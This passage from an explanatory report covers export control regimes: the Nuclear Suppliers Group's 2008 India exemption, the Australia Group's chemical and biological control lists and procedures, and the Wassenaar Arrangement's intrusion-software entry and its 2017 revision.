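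The exemption effectively left trade with India to each government's own policy. By 2012 the French company Areva had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium and Kazakhstan was supplying more. American companies had not started trading because they worried about India's liability law for nuclear accidents. So India got fuel, the import Kimball had worried about, well before the American reactor sales that supporters had promised. The critics got one of their conditions in 2011, when the group adopted the general rule against supplying enrichment and reprocessing technology to states outside the treaty. India protested that this went back on its clean exemption.

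American legislators had also worried that if India tested a weapon and the United States stopped its exports, French and Russian companies could undercut that decision by taking over the business. In the law approving the American agreement, Congress made it national policy to try to persuade other suppliers to stop too. The group's text allows the United States to make that request at a meeting but does not require other suppliers to comply.

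### Russia's fuel and China's reactors

Russia had been supplying India before the exemption. In the late 1990s it planned to sell India power reactors, and it argued that the deal came under their 1988 nuclear cooperation agreement, which was made four years before the full-scope rule. The United States asked for evidence that the agreement had included a commercial contract for those reactors. Russia provided none and went ahead with the deal. The guidelines gave its argument some support, because they exempt older "agreements or contracts" and set no standard for how specific an agreement must be.

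Russia defended its fuel sales differently, by invoking the exception for safe operation. In 2001 it sent fuel to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. Almost all the other members thought this broke the guidelines, and Russia suspended the shipments in 2004. By 2006 the United States was seeking its own exemption for India, and few members objected when Russia resumed the shipments with the same justification.

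China joined the group in 2004, having already sold Pakistan two reactors at Chashma. It told the other members it would keep supplying fuel for those reactors but did not mention plans for more. In 2006 Pakistani officials said that more reactors were coming and that China would not announce them until the American agreement with India had gone through. China announced Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 in 2010 and said an earlier pact with Pakistan covered them, but offered no proof of a prior contract. The United States has formally contested the claim since then, but by 2017 the members were no longer actively pursuing the matter together, and China was building more reactors at Karachi.

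The United States asked the group to exempt India and waited for every member to consent, whereas Russia and China made these sales under their own interpretations of the existing rules. Both India and Pakistan obtained nuclear imports without opening all their facilities to inspection.

### How consensus protects members and excludes India

Under the guidelines, if an importer tests a weapon or violates IAEA safeguards, members should consult promptly, avoid undermining one another's measures in the meantime, and agree on a response, which may include ending nuclear trade. There is no comparable procedure for a supplier accused of breaking the rules. Because the group decides by consensus, the accused member could veto any penalty. Even without a veto, the others would have reason to hesitate, because expelling Russia or China would free a major reactor exporter from its commitment to the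 guidelines.

Officials who spoke to Hibbs were broadly confident that no member would knowingly approve trigger-list exports to a country seeking nuclear weapons. They worried instead that Russian and Chinese competition might weaken safety and security standards.

Admitting a new member also requires consensus. In 2011 the United States suggested that the group either rewrite its membership criteria to fit India or treat them as factors to consider, so that a state could join without meeting all of them. India meets every criterion except being party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent agreement. Sood (2018) argues in *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* that this raises the old, unsettled question of whether the group is for states with the same principles or for every state able to export nuclear goods.

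American pressure had overcome the smaller states' resistance to the exemption in 2008, and by the end of 2016 it may have worn down nearly all the remaining doubters about India's membership. It did not work on China. China said at one point that it would not support India's entry while the United States kept China out of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Some participants also thought China did not want to strengthen India's claim to a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In January 2019 China said publicly that India would have to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty first, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

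Members also feared that India, once admitted, would use its own veto to block Pakistan. Rafael Grossi, a former chairman of the group, obtained India's agreement in principle not to do so, but China did not change its position.

### The Khan network and suppliers outside the group

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of middlemen and workshops in several countries. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where they found centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

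Neither Pakistan nor Malaysia belonged to the suppliers group. Khan had also turned his purchasing network into a sales network, so Pakistan, which the group had failed to stop in the 1970s, became a source for other countries. Such networks adapt to controls. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that officials pay too little attention to what drives this adaptation, and so keep reacting to new methods after they appear.

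In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to pass and enforce laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution extended the duty to have export controls far beyond the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it did not oblige countries to use the group's lists or to refuse exports that its members had refused.

India pledged to adhere to the group's guidelines in a letter to the IAEA two days after it received the exemption. It had hesitated because the guidelines change and it has no vote on the changes, so the 2008 decision asks the group's chair to consult India about amendments. The guidelines published by the IAEA (2011) make adherence one of the conditions for receiving enrichment or reprocessing technology, though India is ineligible anyway as long as it stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

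A pledge like this suits a country like India, which had a lot to gain from a reputation for restraint. It protects much less against a supplier that makes its money by selling to customers the members refuse to supply.

### Whether the controls slowed anyone down

Judging what supply controls achieved requires knowing how fast a weapons programme would have advanced without them. R. Scott Kemp argued in a 2014 article that the controls were failing because governments had misunderstood what kept countries from building a bomb. Policymakers assumed that all but a few advanced industrial nations needed foreign technology to do so. Kemp called this belief "misguided", as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported. He drew on the history of gas centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that even developing countries may now be able to build what they need themselves.

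If Kemp is right, export controls cannot permanently stop a determined government, but they might still delay it by years. Lisa Langdon Koch makes a similar argument in *Frustration and Delay* (2019), which concerns the secondary effects of supply controls. A delay can matter a great deal if the government falls, changes its mind or comes under pressure from allies in the meantime.

Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, studied Russia, China and North Korea as suppliers of weapons technology. He concluded that the usual controls hardly affected this trade, though in some cases they could slow a weapons programme, raise its cost or attach a stigma to it.

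India shows how hard it is to judge the effect of supplier restrictions. Rice said that they had not affected India's weapons at all, and India certainly built and tested them. Yet Kimball, in his argument about uranium, assumes that the trade ban had made India choose between using its uranium for electricity and using it for bombs. If so, the ban limited the size of India's arsenal, although it could not prevent India from building one.

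### Collusion between the powerful

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, give a more favourable estimate. They study the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not the suppliers group, but their explanation is relevant to both. They combine two common views of the treaty regime, as a cartel in which powerful states force others to go without nuclear weapons and as a grand bargain that most states accept because they benefit. They argue that each mechanism needs the other. Some states will comply only under coercion, which works only if the superpowers cooperate, because a state under pressure from one could otherwise turn to the other for protection. But coercion takes substantial resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply voluntarily.

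The superpowers had a selfish reason to cooperate, because earlier proliferation had disrupted politics within their own alliances. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion through the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and test their theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. Their estimate covers the whole regime, including threats and alliance pressure, so it does not show how much export controls contributed.

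The early history of the suppliers group fits this account. In the 1980s Washington and Moscow shared intelligence to stop South Africa's weapons programme, while developing countries complained that the group was a cartel. Cooperation weakened once the major suppliers each had a favoured customer outside the treaty, which was India for Russia and later the United States, and Pakistan for China. In 2008 the strongest suppliers worked together again, this time to relax a rule that several small states with little nuclear industry wanted to keep.

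## The Australia Group's chemical and biological lists

In 1984 a United Nations mission found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Iraq had acquired many of the materials through ordinary trade, some of them from companies in Western countries. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons, but no treaty banned making or owning them until the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997.

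Several governments responded in April 1984 by requiring export licences for certain chemicals. Each government drew up its own list and applied it differently, and buyers tried to exploit the differences, according to *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), a booklet by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls. In April 1985 Australia, which still chairs the Australia Group, proposed that the governments agree on common controls. Fifteen countries met in Brussels that June.

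At first the group dealt only with chemical weapons and their precursors, the chemicals used to make them. In the late 1980s it emerged that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Brockmann writes that the affair led to much stronger export controls. Controls on precursors alone were not enough, because a country with a suitable plant may be able to make the precursors it can no longer buy. Iraq's nuclear programme exploited a similar gap when it bought unlisted tools to make listed equipment.

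### From one list to five

The list of precursors had 63 entries in April 2005 and 65 at the start of 2020. Members added 24 in February 2020 and one more in 2023. The Australia Group's *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025), dated 1 October, has 91 entries after one further addition.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own lists of chemicals, called schedules, and the Australia Group's list indicates which of its chemicals appear in them. In 2005, 24 of the 63 chemicals on the group's list were not in the schedules. Members therefore require licences for many chemicals that the treaty does not list, and other countries have long objected to this.

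Members first acted against biological weapons in 1990 and formally widened the group's scope in 1991. In June 1993 their experts completed a package of controls on pathogens and the equipment for producing them. In 1995 members amended the biological lists after new revelations about Iraq's biological weapons programme.

Pathogens are harder to control than chemicals in one respect. A chemical weapons programme needs large quantities of precursors, but a pathogen reproduces, so a small sample may be enough. The group has therefore always controlled more than samples. Its lists also cover production equipment and, since at least 2005, genetic material associated with a listed organism's ability to cause disease.

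The group had six lists in 2005. It later merged two lists of pathogens, and the Australia Group now publishes five:

- chemical weapons precursors
- chemical manufacturing facilities and equipment, with related technology and software
- biological equipment, with related technology and software
- human and animal pathogens and toxins
- plant pathogens.

Members also remove items from the lists. In July 2022 they removed cholera toxin from the list of human and animal pathogens and toxins and added four marine toxins, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). The group has also kept "warning" lists of goods whose purchase can be a sign of a weapons programme, according to *Australia Group (AG)*, an overview by South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO.

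### The guidelines of 2002

For its first 17 years, the group had no formal public guidelines on how members should use the lists. Members adopted some in June 2002. The text begins "The Government of xxx", so any government can insert its name and adopt it. Under its nine clauses, a government undertakes the following:

1. It controls transfers that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons, whether a state or a terrorist group would use them. It does not aim to impede trade that could not contribute to such weapons.
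2. It applies the guidelines to every transfer of a listed item, though it may use faster procedures for destinations with "consistently excellent" non-proliferation records. It refuses a transfer if it judges that the item is meant for a weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion.
3. It backs its controls with national law, including penalties.
4. It weighs at least six factors: any record of clandestine purchasing, the receiving country's chemical and biological capabilities and aims, the plausibility of the stated use, the buyer's own record, the strength of export controls in the receiving country, and the relevant treaties.
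5. Before approving a listed item, it satisfies itself that the buyer will not re-export the item or that the receiving government would control the re-export under the same guidelines. Otherwise it must obtain assurances that nobody will re-export the item without its consent.
6. It does not let exporters defeat the controls by putting a listed component into an unlisted machine, if the component is the machine's principal element and a buyer could feasibly remove it. Nor does it let them sell a whole plant designed to make a chemical or biological weapon or a listed precursor.
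7. It may attach further conditions, control unlisted items, or restrict exports for other reasons of public policy that its treaty obligations allow.
8. It exchanges relevant information with other governments that apply the guidelines.
9. It encourages all states to adhere to them.

The sixth clause would cover a case like Rabta because it applies to a complete plant of any size. The fourth clause makes officials consider whether another government has already refused the same buyer, even when nobody has a duty to consult about that refusal.

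Further provisions applied only to the group's members. Members had to have a catch-all control and follow the no-undercut rule. They also agreed on common approaches to buyers' written undertakings and to chemical mixtures. Members of the European Union could apply the guidelines to trade with one another in light of their EU commitments.

Under the catch-all provision, a firm needs a licence to export an unlisted item if its government tells it that the item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. If the firm is itself aware of such a purpose, it must notify the government, which decides whether to require a licence. The group announced that it was the first export control regime to put a catch-all clause in its public guidelines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a catch-all control two years later.

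The current guidelines date from June 2015. In that version, the Australia Group moved the catch-all provision from the members' section to the main text, so non-members that adopt the guidelines now accept it too. Members also added the role of brokers and the risk that terrorists could obtain an item to the factors that officials weigh. Members must now have or set up measures to act against illicit brokering, because a broker can arrange a sale without handling the goods.

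### Controls on biological know-how

At the same meeting in June 2002, members agreed for the first time to control the intangible transfer of knowledge that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Such a transfer involves no physical shipment, as when a scientist emails a production method to a colleague abroad or explains it to a visitor. Members also decided to control the technology, meaning the know-how, associated with listed biological equipment.

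American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". In 2024 the United States began to control certain automated machines that make peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and the related know-how. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected licence applications to cover foreign students and staff at American universities and foreign employees of American biochemical firms (*Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions*, 2024).

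Know-how is hard to control because it can cross a border without going through customs. Brockmann notes that concern about proliferation has shifted towards knowledge that scientists share in international research, while the group's membership criteria still refer to manufacturers, exporters and countries of transit. He adds that governments differ in how they apply export controls to technology shared or stored in the cloud. A university could therefore face different rules for the same file in two member countries.

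### What happens after a refusal

In June 1993, members described the no-undercut rule in stronger terms than the guidelines use. They announced that they had agreed on procedures to ensure that one member's refusal "would be respected by all other members", which sounds like a ban on making the refused sale. Under the guidelines, a licence for an essentially identical export "will only be granted after consultations with that participant", meaning the member that refused, so the second government must consult the first but does not need its consent. This reading fits the second clause, which leaves every decision to the exporting government.

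The definition of "essentially identical" is badly worded. The condition that the item must be going to the same consignee presumably applies to chemicals and pathogens as well as equipment, though read literally it might apply only to equipment. In that case, a single refusal to sell a chemical to one buyer would oblige every member to consult before selling that chemical to anyone, which members can hardly have intended.

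In a hypothetical case, a trading company outside the group orders a 50-litre fermenter, a vessel for growing microorganisms, from a Danish manufacturer and says it is for a vaccine laboratory. The manufacturer has to apply for a licence because the controls cover fermenters of 20 litres or more. The limit was 100 litres until June 2002, when members lowered it because of concern about terrorists. Danish officials contact the laboratory, which has never heard of the order, and refuse the licence. They then send the other members a denial notification, which is confidential partly to protect the manufacturer's business.

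A month later the trading company orders a similar fermenter from an Italian firm. Italian officials check the notifications, find the Danish refusal and consult Danish officials, who explain what the laboratory told them. Italy will probably refuse the licence too, but it may approve the sale if it has better information, for example that the order was for a different laboratory and the company made a clerical error. Denmark can also rescind its refusal, which ends Italy's duty to consult.

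Italy would have no duty to consult if the second order came from a different company, even one with the same owners, because the consignee would be different. It would also have no duty if Denmark had used its catch-all control to refuse an unlisted fermenter, because the guidelines only encourage members to exchange information about such refusals. A practical reason for this exception is that an unlisted fermenter normally needs no licence, so Italian officials may never see the order.

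The consultation has some value even when it cannot block a sale. The Italian officials learn why Denmark was suspicious and cannot later claim ignorance, and Denmark learns that the company has tried elsewhere. The Australia Group (2024) reported that members had agreed on the importance of the no-undercut policy and the handling of denials. But denials are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many sales such consultations have stopped.

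### How members change the lists

The Australia Group publishes the factors that members consider when they add, change or remove an item. Members consider whether anyone has used or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons, and whether it has significant potential for such use. They also consider whether a control would hinder weapons programmes, and whether governments could enforce it at a reasonable economic and administrative cost. These factors guide the discussion but are not binding. Members updated them in 2024 so that the lists could adapt to new technologies.

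National experts do much of the technical work in the New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting, where they discuss developments in chemistry and biology. The group used to call experts together only when a technical subject was on the agenda, but later made the meeting permanent. Licensing and policy officials consider proposals in a separate Implementation Meeting. They decide by consensus, and changes to the lists usually don't need further approval from the annual plenary, the group's main decision-making meeting.

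The group normally meets once between plenaries, and members can complete a decision after any meeting through a silence procedure. They provisionally accept a change, set a deadline, and adopt the change if no member objects by then. Officials can therefore consult their capitals without delaying the decision until the next meeting, and governments with no strong view need not respond.

The group also has more permanent staff support than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Australia provides the chair and a small secretariat, and Australian agencies lead the technical subgroups. Brockmann credits the permanent chair with preserving knowledge and keeping initiatives going, but warns that other members may leave too much of the work to Australia.

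### The chemicals added after the Novichok poisonings

Novichok agents are nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. On 4 March 2018, attackers used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess, a British woman, later died after exposure to a Novichok agent in nearby Amesbury.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to the treaty's schedules by consensus in November 2019. Russia is a party, so it could have blocked that decision. The Australia Group separately considered export controls on the precursors in Bratislava on 5 and 6 February 2020. No member objected before the silence procedure ended on 28 February, and the Australia Group (2020) announced the same day that it had added the precursors to its control list.

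The United States imposed export controls on the 24 new chemicals on 17 June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) estimated that the whole package, which also covered one virus and certain equipment for growing cells, would require no more than 25 additional licence applications a year. Members had adopted the proposal less than a month after receiving it, but almost two years after the attack in Salisbury.

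In 2023 members noticed that they had also failed to control a chemical useful for making some of the precursors they had listed in 2020. They added it that June, and the United States followed in December 2024. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's experts had made a similar mistake with centrifuges and the tubes used to make them.

These controls make chemical and biological weapons harder to acquire, but they can do little about a government that already has the agents or can make them without imports.

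### The software for DNA synthesis machines

In the biological example, the group already listed certain machines that assemble DNA or similar genetic material from a digital sequence, but not the software for them. American officials worried that someone with such a machine and suitable software could produce a pathogen or toxin without first obtaining a controlled organism or its genetic material.

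The United States proposed a national control on the software in November 2020 and invited comments. Australia Group members considered the software at a virtual meeting in May 2021 and finalized their decision on 6 August, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The American rule took effect on 5 October. It covers software designed for the listed machines that is also "capable of" designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data.

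The Federal Register (2021) records one commenter's objection to the words "capable of". The commenter argued that they could cover products designed for quite different purposes, and that an exporter might not know what its product could do. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a control limited to software designed for making pathogens or toxins would be far too narrow. Almost nobody sells software for that purpose, so such a control would miss ordinary research tools that someone could misuse. The final wording partly meets the objection by requiring that the software also be designed for a listed machine.

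Another commenter feared that the control would damage trade and research with American allies. The bureau replied that exports of the software to the group's member countries would generally not need a licence. A third wanted all members to adopt the control so that American firms would not be at a disadvantage. The group's decision met that request. A commenter who supported the control pointed out that a user might alter a machine's software to avoid built-in screening for dangerous sequences. Gene synthesis companies use similar screening on customers' orders.

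### How quickly national law follows

Governments vary a good deal in how long they take to put the group's decisions into national law. The table compares several American rules with the meetings at which members considered the changes. It draws on the rules already mentioned, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions* (2015), and the International Trade Compliance Update's *US BIS Amends EAR to Implement 2015 Australia Group Decisions and Understandings* (2016).

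| Change | Group meeting | American rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger of two pathogen lists | November 2013 | June 2015 | 19 months |
| One precursor | February 2015 | June 2016 | 16 months |
| 24 precursors after Salisbury | February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 months |
| Software for DNA synthesis machines | May 2021 | October 2021 | 5 months |
| Four marine toxins | July 2022 | January 2023 | 6 months |
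| One precursor omitted in 2020 | June 2023 | December 2024 | 18 months |
| Peptide synthesis machines | June 2024 | December 2024 | 6 months |

American officials had already identified the 2020 precursors and the DNA software for control before the group acted, which probably helped them finish the rules quickly. They had also published a proposal on peptide machines in 2023. The precursor that members added in June 2023 had to wait because the bureau combined the decisions of four meetings into a single rule.

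These delays are shorter than some in the nuclear regime, but they are only for the United States, and other members may have been slower.

### Why members prefer catch-all controls for new technology

To list a machine, members have to agree on the properties that make it dangerous, and these may still be changing when the technology is new. A limit that seems sensible this year could exclude next year's models or affect every laboratory that buys a machine. The control on peptide synthesisers, for example, applies to automated machines above a certain production scale. Members could use scale as the measure only because manufacturers already made machines of a recognisable type.

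Members also have economic reasons to wait. Brockmann writes that governments may want to support scientific cooperation and avoid losing business. They have to consider whether buyers could get the same technology elsewhere, and they may disagree about how risky it is. Many therefore prefer to talk to the companies and researchers involved, and to use a catch-all control when a particular export worries them.

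A catch-all control suits this situation because officials can apply it to a suspicious buyer without defining the technology. They can stop the sale of a new machine to a weapons laboratory while letting a vaccine maker buy the same machine without a licence. They don't need consensus in the group or a new list entry, so they can act as soon as they learn of the order.

However, the no-undercut rule does not cover catch-all refusals. Members have the weakest duty to coordinate on new technologies, which they are also least certain how to handle. If one government stops a sale because of secret intelligence, another may let its own firm make the same sale without asking why the first refused. Listing the item would fix this, at least for orders from the same buyer, but members would first have to agree on a definition.

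### What the group has announced about AI

The chair's public statements suggest that members have discussed AI at three plenaries in a row. The June 2024 statement listed AI among subjects that included DNA synthesis, synthetic chemistry and automation. In July 2025 the Australia Group (2025) reported that members had discussed emerging technology, including AI, and had "noted both its benefits and risks". The Australia Group (2026) repeated the phrase almost word for word in its statement of 12 June.

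None of the three statements announces a control on an AI model or describes a particular danger from one. That is weak evidence about what experts discuss in private. Brockmann observes that large parts of the annual statement are standard wording that the group repeats with small changes. The lists are better evidence, because they are public and any new control would have to appear there. Members revise them between plenaries, and the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) is dated 12 March. None of the five lists is about AI models.

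Brockmann sees a risk that governments will deal with AI and similar technologies through national controls and smaller coalitions instead of the Australia Group. Several existing regimes have an interest in AI, and each new forum needs officials and experts who could otherwise work in the group. He warns that this could split the technical discussion of chemical and biological risks and weaken the group's position as a trusted source of standards.

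### Members, adherents and countries outside

The group grew from 15 countries in 1985 to 30 in 1996 and 40 in 2007. Only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined since, bringing the total to 42 countries, and the European Union is also a full participant. China has no vote in the Australia Group, but its opposition still keeps India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

An applicant must be a party in good standing to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. It must also make, export or transship listed items, control everything on the lists, punish violations, and have a system for sharing denial notifications. It first sends an expression of interest, and members decide by a silence procedure whether to consider a formal application. They then examine the application and decide by consensus. Brockmann stresses that members apply the criteria without exceptions, unlike the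 Nuclear Suppliers Group, which made an exception to its supply rules for India.

Russia and China are not members of the Australia Group. Russia's absence has made some of the group's work easier since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Brockmann finds that the group has been more consistent than the other regimes in agreeing changes to its lists. Its members can also criticise Russia openly, and in 2026 they expressed concern about its alleged involvement in poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. But Brockmann finds no major reform in the past ten years, despite the members' political agreement and analysts' calls for one.

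The members also cannot control what Russian and Chinese firms sell. In 2025 and 2026 they expressed grave concern about the alleged use against Ukraine of chloropicrin, a choking agent that also has civilian uses. They asked the "international community" to place strict controls on its export, but suppliers outside the group can ignore the request.

Since 2014, other countries have been able to become adherents by notifying the chair of their pledge, which members neither approve nor verify. Kazakhstan became the first adherent in 2015 and remained the only one for ten years. Albania followed on 20 May 2025, and Montenegro later that year. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to adhere but had not sent a formal notification by June 2025.

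Brockmann suggests several reasons why so few countries have become adherents. Some governments see adherence as second-class membership, and it does not lead automatically to full membership. Others think they already meet their treaty obligations and would gain little. The group has promised adherents information and help, but its website does not specify what they will receive. The Philippines and Singapore have adopted the lists in their national controls without becoming adherents.

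Far more countries use the lists than have joined or adhered. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to have export controls, and many then set up their first national systems. Most of these countries use some version of the group's lists, often by copying the European Union's list, which incorporates them. They control the same goods as the members, but they receive no denial notifications and have no duty to consult before approving a sale that a member refused.

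### The dispute over peaceful uses

Countries outside the Australia Group have complained about it for decades. During negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, non-aligned states argued that the treaty's article on economic and technical development would prohibit barriers to the chemical trade. They raised similar objections in later talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Brockmann describes a lasting perception of the group as secret, exclusive and "cartel-like", because a limited membership meets in private to write rules that affect everyone else.

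China has taken up this complaint at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions on international cooperation for "peaceful uses" in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many governments understood them as criticizing all the export control regimes for denying other countries the benefits of science and technology. Brockmann attributes the resolutions' wide support partly to older grievances about sanctions, national export controls and individual licensing decisions. The rivalry between China and the United States also contributed.

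The members reply that their controls affect very little trade. According to Romania's National Agency for Export Controls, the controls affect sales only to a small number of countries with evidence of interest in chemical or biological weapons, and are not meant to favour the members' own industries. The members also argue that licensing makes trade possible, because a firm will sell a sensitive product more readily if officials have checked the buyer. The Australia Group (2025) wrote in its anniversary statement that the controls provide the "confidence, trust and assurance" needed for legitimate trade and scientific cooperation. The members also point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to help anyone make chemical weapons, and argue that export licences are a way of meeting this obligation.

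The available figures support the claim that the burden is small. The United States expected at most 25 extra applications a year from the 2020 changes and about 40 from the control on peptide machines. But these are estimates for one country, and they do not show how many orders officials refused or how many buyers gave up. Only members know about refusals, so a country that suspects unfair treatment has no way to check.

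Members also apply looser export controls to one another than to outsiders. In December 2023 the United States removed some licence requirements for some pathogens and toxins going to member countries, according to the Federal Register. This may be reasonable, since members have accepted the same controls and share information about suspicious buyers. It also gives outsiders a reason to join. But a laboratory in a non-member country may need a licence for a sample that a laboratory in a member country can buy without one, even if both do the same peaceful research. That is hard to reconcile with the members' repeated assurance that they apply their licensing measures without discrimination.

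No member has voted for any of the three resolutions. Most voted against them, but India abstained each time, and Argentina abstained twice before voting against the third. Kazakhstan, then the only adherent, voted for all three. A government can evidently follow the group's lists and still object to a few countries writing them.

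## The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement put hacking software under export control in 2013. They had no listed machine to tie the control to, unlike the Australia Group with its control on DNA synthesis software. Their wording also covered the work of people who protect computers, and they took four years to correct it.

Thirty-three countries founded the regime in the Dutch town of Wassenaar, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013). At first the regime's dual-use list covered surveillance products only if they used, or could break, a certain standard of encryption.

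That changed after the Arab Spring of 2011. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) recounts reports that Western companies had supplied surveillance tools to governments in the region accused of serious human rights violations. Some of these tools were spyware, which someone can secretly install on a phone or computer to monitor it remotely. Two well-known products were Gamma International's FinFisher and Hacking Team's Remote Control System. Eurasia Review's *Exporting Surveillance* mentions reports that the Ethiopian government had used European products to spy on people living in the United States and the United Kingdom.

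### What members listed in 2013

At their December 2013 plenary, members adopted a French proposal on systems that search and index internet traffic and a British one on what the British called "offensive cyber tools". The British proposal became the entry on intrusion software. Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* reproduces the definition. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

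Members did not list intrusion software itself. They listed three things connected with it:

- systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- software specially designed for the same tasks
- know-how required to develop intrusion software.

In a typical spyware product, the intrusion software is the program hidden on the victim's phone. The seller needs a licence for the system that a police officer uses to create that program, send it to the phone and control it, but not for the program itself. Slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement give two reasons for this choice. Each instance of intrusion software is different, and any infected device could be an export violation. A traveller who flew abroad with an infected laptop might have broken the law without knowing it.

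Privacy International cautiously welcomed both entries, but thought the French entry set so many conditions that some of the most worrying systems might escape it, and that the British entry might cover more than members intended.

### Why security researchers objected

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw to get in. Spyware companies need exploits, but so do the people who find and fix flaws.

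The entry on intrusion software put a heavier burden on reporting a software flaw privately than on publishing it. Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a German company's browser. To show that the flaw is serious, she emails the company an exploit and an explanation of how it works. The exploit fits the definition of intrusion software because it gets past the browser's protections and makes the browser run outside instructions. Her explanation is know-how for developing such software, so she may need a licence to send it. She could post the same explanation online without a licence, because export rules generally exempt published information, but criminals would then see it too.

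Penetration testing raised a similar problem. Companies hire specialists to attack their networks and find weak points before criminals do. The specialists' tools may create exploits, deliver them and control the compromised machines, much as a spyware operator's system does.

The entry also threatened to slow the response to cross-border attacks. If hackers break into a bank with offices in five countries, its staff and outside experts need to exchange details of the attackers' software within hours. Some of those details could count as controlled know-how, and under the American rule on deemed exports, explaining them even to a foreign colleague in the same building could require a licence.

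### The American draft and the renegotiation

The European Union added the entry to its list in 2014. On 20 May 2015, the United States published a draft rule for comment that confirmed much of what the researchers feared. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) stated that the entry included penetration testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

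Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exemptions. Officials would have looked favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to commercial partners in certain countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They would normally have refused anything that had or supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. They could also have demanded parts of a product's source code.

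The Bureau of Industry and Security said it did not know what the rule's impact would be and asked companies about it. The bureau received almost 300 comments, which its *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups into three objections: the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, they placed a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and the control on know-how could cripple security research.

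The bureau could have softened its own draft, but the wording came from the shared list, which other members were already applying. The United States therefore renegotiated the wording with them in 2016 and 2017, and the members published the result in December 2017.

| Part of the entry | 2013 | Since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and equipment | For generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software | For generating, commanding and controlling, or delivering it |
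| Software | The same tasks | The same change, and an exemption for products limited to basic updates and upgrades |
| Know-how for developing intrusion software | No exemption for security work | Exempt if people exchange it for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response |

The phrase "command and control" narrowed the entry to tools that direct intrusion software. The old wording could have covered a defender's tool that communicated with a hostile program only to study it.

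The exemption for know-how, by contrast, depends entirely on why someone sends the information. The American researcher can now email her explanation to the browser company without a licence, but she needs one to sell the same explanation to a foreign spyware company.

The 2017 changes left some security work in doubt. Bromley and Maletta point out that the changes do not explicitly exclude testing tools or exploits. The *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) reports continuing uncertainty about specialists who develop an exploit to test a client's defences but never report the flaw to the software's maker. Only the United Kingdom has published guidance specifically on this entry, and it did so in 2015, before the wording changed.

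Another correction might be harder to get today. Russia can block any change, and members have reportedly had more trouble agreeing on entries for new technologies since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### The American rule of 2021

The United States published its final approach in October 2021. *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the department wanted to "help ensure that U.S. companies are not fueling authoritarian practices". The rule was due to take effect in January 2022, but the department postponed it to 7 March, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). By then more than eight years had passed since the plenary, though the United States already controlled many of these products because of their encryption.

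The rule includes a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets a company export listed items without applying for a licence if the destination, user and purpose all qualify. In an example based on the 2021 text, an American firm makes a penetration testing product that falls only under the new entry.

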